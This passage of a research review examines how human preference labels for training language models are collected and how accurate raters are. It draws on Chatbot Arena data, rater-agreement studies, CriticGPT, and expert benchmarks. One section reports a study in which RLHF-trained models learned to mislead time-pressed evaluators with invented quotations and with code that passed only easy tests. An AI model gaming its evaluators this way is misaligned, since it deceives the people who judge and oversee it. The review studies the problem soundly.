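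To find the more demanding requests, Li and colleagues had a language model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, such as whether a prompt was specific, needed knowledge of a field or involved solving a problem. They classified the prompts that met at least six, about 20%, as hard. "What is cake" met one criterion. A request for a hydroponic nutrient solution for lettuce, with the exact amount of each nutrient, met six, as did a long message from someone who wanted to run an email server at home over two internet connections, one of which charged by the megabyte.

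The rankings changed when only hard prompts were counted. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on all English prompts but fell well behind on the hard ones. Easy prompts had hidden much of the difference between the two models. Chiang and colleagues found a similar effect when they had a model judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations.

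A prompt can meet six of the criteria and still be easy to judge. One of Li and colleagues' examples asks for a step-by-step solution to a well-known integral, which any mathematics student can look up. The 20% therefore measures how demanding the requests were, and an unknown share of those prompts would need a specialist to judge.

In November 2025, LMArena added Arena Expert, a category for the hardest prompts from expert users. *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* also introduced rankings by field, including one for law and government and one for medicine and healthcare. Expert prompts are presumably a smaller share of traffic than hard prompts, since the category is more selective.

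LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares expert and general rankings from December 2025:

| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 5-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and a 105-point lead means winning about 65%. Two models that seemed equally good to general users were therefore clearly different on expert prompts. A company that trained a reward model on the general votes might have learned little about what the experts preferred.

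LMArena attributes the difference to experts' higher standards, but expert users also ask different questions, and the category doesn't separate the two effects. If the questions explain the gap, the main problem with general voters' data is that it includes too few questions like these, but if the judging explains it, general voters make label errors on such questions. LMArena could test this by showing the expert prompts and answers to ordinary voters and checking whether they prefer the same model as the experts.

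### Can someone who needed help judge it?

People often ask a chatbot for help because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether a contract clause is enforceable may not be able to tell a correct reply from a wrong one that sounds confident.

Chiang and colleagues checked users' votes against more careful judgments. They randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, judged the answers without knowing which model had written which. The students checked facts with search engines and similar sources, and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

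| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Users agreed with expert 1 | Users agreed with expert 2 | The experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Users' judgments matched the experts' fairly well. In the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo, users agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. But users chose the weaker models more often than the experts did, and the researchers attributed most of the disagreement between the two groups to users' mistakes and overlooked factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mainly on prompts without a right answer.

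The students had more time and took more care than the users, but they weren't specialists in the subjects the users asked about. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used "expert" in the same way, counting 58 labelers as experts because most were graduate students. A pharmacist might have found errors that both the users and the students missed, and a random sample of Arena battles probably contains few questions for a pharmacist. The check therefore supports users' votes on everyday requests, but it can't establish how accurate those votes are on professional ones.

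A good reply to the objection is that users know things about their request that nobody else does, such as what they want the answer for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters, who saw only the prompt, might misread what the customer had intended. Users can also try the answer out. The person with the email server can change the settings and see whether messages arrive, and the person with the missing invoice can follow the suggested steps and see whether it turns up. A rater can't run these tests without the server or the invoices. So when a user and a student disagreed about an Arena battle, the user may sometimes have been right.

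This reply is strongest when the user tries the answer before voting, which Arena doesn't require. A visitor who wants to see the models' names has a reason to vote quickly. The person with the lettuce would need several weeks and a second batch of lettuce to compare two nutrient solutions. A developer could ask users again after they have had time to act on an answer, but some would never reply.

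For some requests, users can't judge the response even by waiting to see how it works out. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a will can check that it names the right children and leaves the house to the right one. A lawyer could tell them in a few minutes whether a court would accept it, but they can't learn this from experience because nobody will test the will until after they die.

Users may also vote for qualities that a company doesn't want in its product. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, as saying that his team could fairly easily tune a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to reach the top of Arena. The released version wasn't tuned this way and ranked lower. Zuckerberg said the company would be guided mainly by its products instead. Meta's users may want different things from Arena's visitors, so even accurate votes from one group can be a poor guide to what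 the other wants.

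## How non-experts choose between answers they cannot check

Some prompts get into the data even though the rater can't judge the answers on their merits. The rater usually picks one anyway, so the choice must depend on something other than correctness.

### Early signs at Anthropic

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared Anthropic models with 200 million to 52 billion parameters. MTurk workers chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn, making about 6,000 comparisons in all. The models' Elo scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed.

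Askell and colleagues didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the similar scores on the judging, because the workers had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. But scores could also level off if the workers judged perfectly and asked only easy questions, which the 13-billion-parameter model already answered well. The scores alone can't show whether the labels were wrong or harder prompts were missing. Having more careful judges rate the same conversations might have shown which.

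Anthropic's 2022 data shows clearer signs of poor judging. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", yet the raters often preferred replies with broken web links. Testing a link takes no expertise, so the problem was that raters didn't check.

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters was measured on about 320 pairs. On those pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it had learned from raters' choices. So some of the raters' mistakes were probably random and averaged out in training.

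Other mistakes may not have averaged out. Bai and colleagues tested the reward model on comparisons that researchers had written, and it chose the better answer 86% of the time. In three comparisons, it confidently chose the worse one. Each time, the better answer admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough and sounded sophisticated but contained misleading information. The worst failure was on a question about how US presidential elections work. The better answer apologized for not knowing and suggested Google. The reward model strongly preferred an answer that described the Electoral College but gave it 270 electors, with 250 needed to win. The real figures are 538 and 270.

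This example is weaker evidence about raters than it looks. Researchers wrote both answers, and the reward model had trained only on model-written answers, so these two may have been unlike its training data. Some raters could also defend choosing the flawed answer, because it gets the general idea right and the other explains nothing.

### Judging against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known right answers to measure how well people judge answers under time pressure, and what happens after training a model on a reward that resembles their approval.

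In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words, so someone reading at 250 words a minute could read only a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

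The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

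| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. At that error rate, as in the earlier arithmetic, more labels make a reward model worse.

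The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests, and some incorrect programs passed every one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet evaluators were more likely to accept it. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently, and people found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing.

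In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the claim that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They inspected the code and found that the reading model had trained on passages cut to under 500 tokens. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 87% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

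Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena version with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, the new model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They also found that training had cut off about 30% of the programming problems. However, they didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, to reflect realistic human evaluation.

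This criticism greatly weakens the evidence about what normal training does to a model. It weakens the evidence about people much less, because they did accept more wrong answers when the arguments were better. Even before the disputed training, evaluators made mistakes on more than 40% of the reading questions. They probably could have answered most of them with more time, since the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

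### What takes the place of correctness

The best experimental evidence is about confident wording. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. The researchers then carefully labeled 300 examples for each error type themselves, although they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased.

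Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Training a model on these judgments would penalize it for admitting doubt.

Complex language didn't mislead crowdworkers in the same way. Their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers.

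Hosking and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Good answers may also sound more assured, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings. They found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than another model, Command, at the same level of rated quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF encourages assertiveness, because the two models differed in other ways.

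In *But it sounded confident*, participants judged a chatbot's advice about various health problems, and it made little difference to their views whether the advice was phrased confidently or tentatively. They often noticed inaccurate advice, but could miss it when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whatever its tone, so the tentative version may not have sounded tentative enough to test whether tone affects judgment.

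Raters who dislike an answer for one reason may also assume that it has other faults. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although pairing an answer with a different prompt does not make its statements less true. Good prose could likewise make an answer seem more factual.

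The evidence on length is mostly correlational. In a 2023 study by Kabir and others, as summarized by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed the preference to the wordy, chatty style. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, found that AI answers tended to be longer than physicians' and that patients often appreciated the extra detail. Longer answers can be more useful, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake.

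There is even less evidence that formatting affects which answers non-experts choose. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), survey respondents said that clear explanations and an objective tone made them trust AI answers more. But people don't always know what influences them, and clarity involves more than formatting. To test formatting itself, an experiment would need to show raters the same facts with and without headings and bullet points, and check whether their choices changed.

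Raters who cannot check whether an answer is correct may also judge it by whether it agrees with them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that flattered them or took their side. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who write their own prompts are especially prone to this, but that has not been tested.

Correctness affects ratings, but perhaps less than a developer would want. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request said had much smaller effects. These estimates are statistical associations, and they leave out any errors the crowdworkers didn't notice.

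### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

Comparing how experts and non-experts choose between the same answers can show whether non-experts choose at random or lean toward something experts would reject. Random choices do much less harm to a reward model than a shared error.

Medicine provides an example of the milder problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions patients might ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the assistants and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and complete, the best at conveying the right urgency, and the least potentially harmful. The laypeople liked all three about equally. They also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete, though they trusted Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated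 them more accurate. These relationships could easily change in a larger study, since there were few raters and the laypeople were mostly women in their twenties.

*Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) reports a similar result for survey writing. For some questions about political trust, 13 experts clearly preferred one version, while 238 lay participants split fairly evenly. A company that hired only lay raters would have learned almost nothing about which wording was better, however many it asked.

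Experts and non-experts chose in opposite directions when they judged creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The AI passages came either from models given instructions and examples or from ChatGPT fine-tuned on an author's complete works. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The expert readers were 28 people trained in graduate writing programs, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific.

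| AI version | Experts choosing AI for quality | General readers choosing AI for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

(The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios.)

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts marked down passages that an AI detector could recognize, partly because of their clichés, while general readers didn't mind. If a company used general readers' votes on such passages to train its assistant to write fiction, the votes would push the assistant away from what experts like. After fine-tuning had removed most of these habits, both groups preferred the AI passages. Non-experts and experts can therefore agree about one pair of models and disagree about another.

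Much of this is taste, though, so the general readers' choices can't all be called label errors. General readers also agreed with one another very little in the first condition, with a kappa of 0.08 for quality (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.41 for the experts. The experts had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own, so they may have shared a taste that other good writers don't.

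Emotional support falls somewhere between medicine and fiction in how well non-experts can judge it. People know whether a reply comforts them, but a trained judge may notice that it dismisses their problem. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' annotations of the same conversations. In 48% of the conversations with a reply that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A conversation counts toward the 48% even if only one crowdworker differed, so the figure doesn't mean that most crowdworkers were wrong half the time.

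*What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives a better idea of how much averaging helps. Raters scored emotional-support replies on how much they soothed the person, reframed the problem, or endorsed the person's view.

| Agreement between | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

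(The lay raters' row uses a different statistic from the others, so the comparison is approximate.)

The average of several lay raters was closer to the experts than the lay raters' disagreements with one another would suggest. For endorsement, the lay average matched the expert average about as well as one expert matched another, but a sizable gap remained for soothing and reframing.

### Search, practice and time

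A company can try to help raters judge answers by giving them better tools. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people from Prolific whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. The raters could research the facts online but were right only 75.1% of the time, which suggests that raters still make many errors when they have a search engine.

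The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the raters' vote elsewhere raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences, each with a separate group of people. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Only one method significantly improved on this. It showed raters search results and quotations that the AI had selected, without the AI's verdict or reasoning, and raised accuracy to 73.3%, removing about an eighth of the errors.

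Giving raters more of the AI's output created a new kind of error. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters on the same sentences. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the two effects roughly canceled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, likewise warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the assistant.

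Another version showed raters two arguments from the AI, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This debate made raters less likely to follow a wrong verdict but didn't improve their accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments.

Practice improved accuracy more than any of these tools. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The selected evidence then no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Raters may have improved partly because they spent longer on each sentence. They completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and an average of 13 in the last, though the later figure includes people who had AI help to read. A company that hires new raters for each project would lose much of the benefit of practice.

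These experiments covered only single sentences, so they couldn't show whether raters would notice something missing from a whole answer.

### Critiques written by a model

A critique points to specific faults in an answer, so a rater may be able to confirm a fault they wouldn't have found themselves. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

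The contractors whose code reviews were compared with CriticGPT's reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. Contractors could decline a task, but they declined only 4%, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken, and seldom because they didn't know the code well.

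Contractors wrote more complete critiques when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. These critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They still contained more of both than critiques written without AI. Contractors therefore removed some of the model's mistakes but left others in.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the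 benefit of reading a critique, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The result still suggests a cheap way to find labels worth rechecking.

A model can also help people answer questions from professional and academic fields. McAleese and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model answered more questions correctly on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, than either people or the model alone. Multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, however, while a rater comparing two tax opinions may have to notice that neither mentions a relevant exemption.

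Models have had trouble detecting omissions of this kind. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether they could tell complete medical answers from ones that left out information critical to a patient's safety. Their scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a clinic set the models to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, its clinicians would still have to review more than 90% of all answers.

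Results vary with the subject and the model. In *What Users Cannot See*, two AI judges matched the experts' average scores more closely than the lay raters' average did, with agreement of 0.63 to 0.72. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* that individual models from 2024 and early 2025 matched expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine only about two-thirds of the time. Current models are much more capable, so a helper that a company used now would probably match experts more closely than these figures suggest.

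McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether labels made with CriticGPT's help would produce a better assistant, because the experiment would have been expensive. They warned that critic models could introduce consistent biases of their own. Checking whether raters agree might not catch the resulting errors if every rater had read the same mistaken critique.

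## Expert raters and the prompts they write

If non-experts often choose the wrong answer to hard questions, a company can hire people who know the subject. Experts can judge answers to prompts collected from users, write prompts and judge the answers themselves, or write a rubric or reference answer that a machine applies. Hiring experts only as judges mainly reduces label error. Asking them for prompts can also bring in requests that ordinary raters never think of, but experts are also limited in what they know and can judge.

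### Experts judging users' prompts

Nvidia hired specialists to judge many of the collected prompts in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It divided 40,476 samples, each with a request and two answers, among four groups of raters:

| Part | Samples | Share | Extra requirement for raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | None | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
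| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

(STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Agreement is a weighted kappa.)

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each sample. They weren't allowed to use language models, and they explained each choice in a sentence or two.

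The specialists agreed about STEM and code as well as other raters did about general prompts, even though people usually agree less as questions get harder. But Nvidia calculated these figures after filtering. It dropped every sample where any rater had said neither answer was valid. Then, as with HelpSteer2, it kept only the three closest ratings and removed samples with large disagreements. Almost any group of raters would agree well after that, so the figures can't show how often the specialists originally disagreed. Hard requests are also more likely to get two bad answers, and so to be dropped.

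The instructions may have raised agreement too. Nvidia told the code raters to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles, which settled some matters of taste in advance. The companies that managed the raters may also have influenced the labels. Scale AI's raters handled the general, STEM and code prompts, and mostly gave clear preferences. The multilingual raters, from a company called Translated, gave more near-ties. Nvidia's researchers suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to make strong judgments. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers.

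Nvidia had no separate group of raters for law, finance or medicine, so a question about a lease would presumably have gone to the general raters, who didn't need a relevant degree.

### Sending each question to the right expert

A degree in biology doesn't prepare someone to judge an answer about bridge design, although both subjects count as STEM. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare AI answers to their own questions about scientific literature. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 votes from the research community and couldn't judge 17 of them because they didn't know the subject well enough.

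The simulations by Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest how much matching raters to questions can help. Besides the walking task, they tested balancing a pole on a moving cart. Sending each comparison to the best-qualified rater raised the average reward on the balancing task from 396 to 756, though results varied widely across five runs.

When two attempts were very different, a rater who knew about one might know little about the other, so the comparison could fall outside every rater's expertise. The same can happen with text. Suppose a user asks about selling a family business, and one answer focuses on tax while the other focuses on employees' rights. A tax adviser and an employment lawyer could each assess one answer, but neither could be confident about which is better.

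Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by favoring pairs of similar attempts. This raised the reward in the walking task from 890 to 950 but lowered it in the balancing task from 756 to 580, possibly because the similar pairs were uninformative. When they also favored pairs that the reward model was unsure about, the reward was 939 in the walking task and 794 in the balancing task.

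A company would first have to find out which raters are good at which subjects. One suggestion is to measure how much a person's judgments vary across similar questions. That would identify people who guess, but a rater with a firm false belief would look like an expert.

### Specialists voting on their own questions

SciArena has collected 20,832 votes. It began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a closely related field judge 400 of the comparisons, and the second researcher agreed with the first 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same answers again at least two weeks later repeated their earlier choice 94% of the time.

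The votes also seem to depend on the content of the answers. SciArena's voters favored answers whose citations supported their claims and marked down answers whose citations didn't. Users of Search Arena, a similar site open to the general public, favored citations almost equally whether or not they supported the claims. Zhao and colleagues also removed bold text and bullet points from the answers, so their voters had fewer distractions.

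*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes by 357 clinicians on answers to their own medical questions. Half of the votes took 55 seconds or less. The typical preferred answer was about 4,400 characters long and the typical rejected one about 3,800, or roughly 1,350 words together. Reading both at 250 words a minute would take more than five minutes, so most of the clinicians probably skimmed, unless they read while the answers were still appearing. An expert who skims may still find the recommended drug and dose, but is less likely to notice that a warning is missing.

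Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may have cared just as much about accuracy but cited it less because both answers were often correct. Still, bold text made an answer more likely to win, even after Wu and colleagues accounted for length and other features of style. The researchers warn that clinicians may have favored some answers that were persuasive but wrong.

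Programmers can test an answer instead of relying on their impression of it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that runs the code from two models and lets users try the results before voting. For example, two programs for a photo gallery may look equally good as code, but anyone who runs both can see which gallery works. Over five months, the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses, including some by 15 volunteer experts. The paper's rankings are based on 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which the code had run.

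### Experts also have a ceiling

Experts may choose questions they can judge for the same reasons other raters do. If so, their prompts could be more difficult than other raters' prompts, but the difficulty would still be limited by what the experts can judge.

Some companies explicitly ask raters to write prompts in their area of expertise. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, does so in its *Example RLHF guidelines*. Raters write a prompt on an assigned topic in their field, then rank the answers for helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. The guidelines also advise against yes/no questions and very specific queries, because these limit the depth of the response. A pharmacist following these rules would not write "Can I take ibuprofen with lithium?", although a patient might well ask it.

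The specialist sites give weaker evidence, because nobody told their users to stay within their knowledge. About a third of SciArena's questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and nearly half asked about the state of a field or its open challenges. Researchers can compare answers to such questions with what they already know. On MedArena, one clinician asked how to treat moderate asthma, and most doctors could judge the answers. Another asked how to treat a 35-year-old with a rare immune disorder after extensive tests had found no cause. Even a specialist might struggle to choose between two answers to this question, so some clinicians ask questions whose answers they may be unable to judge.

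BigCodeArena's conversations were often about websites, games and diagrams, where the user can see the result. Looking at a working website doesn't show whether another programmer will find its code easy to change. The site's designers chose which programming tools to support, and many of those tools produce something visual. So a site that helps people judge answers can also influence what they ask for.

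The clearest evidence comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI in physics for which specialists contributed 50 unpublished research problems. The organizers wanted the hardest problems the contributors could devise, but each one needed a known solution that was easy to verify and hard to guess. Contributors often took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed some details. The organizers found that quantum field theory provides many calculations that meet these requirements, while other fields provide fewer. The test has seven problems from quantum field theory and two from particle physics, although the mix also depended on whom the organizers knew.

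This selection shows that even leading experts can't easily supply hard questions with checkable answers in every field. But the organizers imposed it, so we can't tell from it what physicists would ask if they could choose freely. Nobody has tested whether experts avoid questions because they would have to judge the answers.

One way around the ceiling is to have experts write the questions that other people bring to them. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test, that 182 legal and financial professionals wrote. They wrote only on topics within their expertise, but could use their clients' questions as well as their own. About 47% of the legal tasks and 26% of the financial ones take a non-expert's point of view. A lawyer can judge the answer to a tenant's question even though the tenant can't. However, the lawyer knows only about tenants who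 sought advice, and may tidy up a question that the tenant would have worded unclearly.

### Tasks drawn from real work

OpenAI started from a list of what people do at work instead of an empty text box. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that consist mainly of computer-based work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on work they had produced in their job. They also matched each task to O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, so the researchers could check how much of the job the tasks covered. On average, five people reviewed each task.

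This addresses missing requests more directly than telling raters to vary their prompts. If an accountant never thinks to write a task about audits, the database shows the gap. The tasks also include up to 38 reference files each and take a professional seven hours on average.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes *GDPWorks*, a newer collection that adds 83 tasks from 36 other occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. Its typical task takes an expert four hours and comes with six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for the tasks OpenAI made public. Some of the source files date from 2026, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

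Even these tasks leave out much of what professionals might ask an assistant. *GDPval* excludes work that needs personal information, proprietary software, conversations with colleagues or extensive unwritten knowledge. MedArena tells clinicians not to submit identifiable patient information. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked scientists, financiers and consultants to write tasks that reflected their expertise, but barred any document that wasn't on the public internet.

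Experts can't easily supply the private documents that preference data lacks. A lawyer who gave an AI company a client's contract would make the data more realistic but would probably breach a duty of confidentiality. Writing an imitation contract avoids the breach, but it takes time and may leave out the oddities that make real contracts difficult.

### When a rubric can replace a preference

*PRBench* and *ProfBench* have experts write a rubric for each task. They are tests, but a developer can also use rubrics like theirs to reward a model during training. For an invented example, a property lawyer might write this rubric for a review of the forty-page lease:

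| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Mentions the clause that lets the landlord end the lease early | +10 |
| Gives the correct notice period | +6 |
| Explains who pays for repairs | +4 |
| Describes a clause that isn't in the lease | −8 |

A common way to score an answer is to add the points for every criterion that applies and divide by the total positive points, here 20. A review that finds the landlord's clause and the notice period but invents another clause scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20, or 40%. A review that misses the landlord's clause but gets the notice period and repairs right scores 50%.

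With this rubric, a machine can check for the landlord's clause even if both reviews omit it. The lawyer has to read the lease only once, however many reviews the developer wants to score, whereas with ordinary preference data someone has to judge every new pair.

But the lawyer's preferences still matter, because they determine the points. If the lawyer had taken off 5 points for an invented clause instead of 8, the first review would have scored 55% and won. A rubric can replace a rater's choice between answers only if the expert can say in advance what matters and how much, and someone else can check whether an answer meets each criterion. When a problem has a single correct result, such as the numerical answer to a physics problem, the developer needs only that result and a reliable way to compare answers with it.

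Experts usually think each other's criteria are sound, but they don't always agree on whether an answer meets them:

| Test | Tasks | What experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | Which piece of work was better | 71% |
| PRBench | 1,100 | Whether a criterion was valid | 93.9% |
| PRBench | 1,100 | Whether an answer met the criteria | Kappa of 0.589 |
| ProfBench | 80 | Whether an answer met a criterion | Kappa of 0.912 |

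(The task counts are for the full tests, while most of the agreement figures come from smaller samples. The two kappas are different versions of the statistic.)

Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to write criteria that most readers would agree on, so the kappa of 0.589 shows how hard that is in law and finance. On the same answers, the language model GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts slightly more (0.605) than they agreed with each other. A company may therefore be able to have a language model apply a rubric. Writing the rubric takes more care, as reviewers for *ProfBench* marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

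Rubrics can also narrow what counts as a good answer. Only 3% of the criteria in *ProfBench* concerned style, so a report could satisfy nearly all of them and still be unpleasant to read. Reasoning accounted for 63% of the criteria, and finding the right information for 34%.

### Judgments that experts can't put into words

Experts don't always judge by the rules they describe. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used scores that nine experts had given to business proposals based on patents. They asked each expert to explain how they scored qualities such as innovation and market size. They then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, giving it either just a description of the expert's background or both the description and the stated criteria.

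Adding the criteria made the model match the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. It made no difference for one expert and helped for another. Training on examples of an expert's scores sometimes worked much better, and for one expert it raised exact matches from 9% to 46%.

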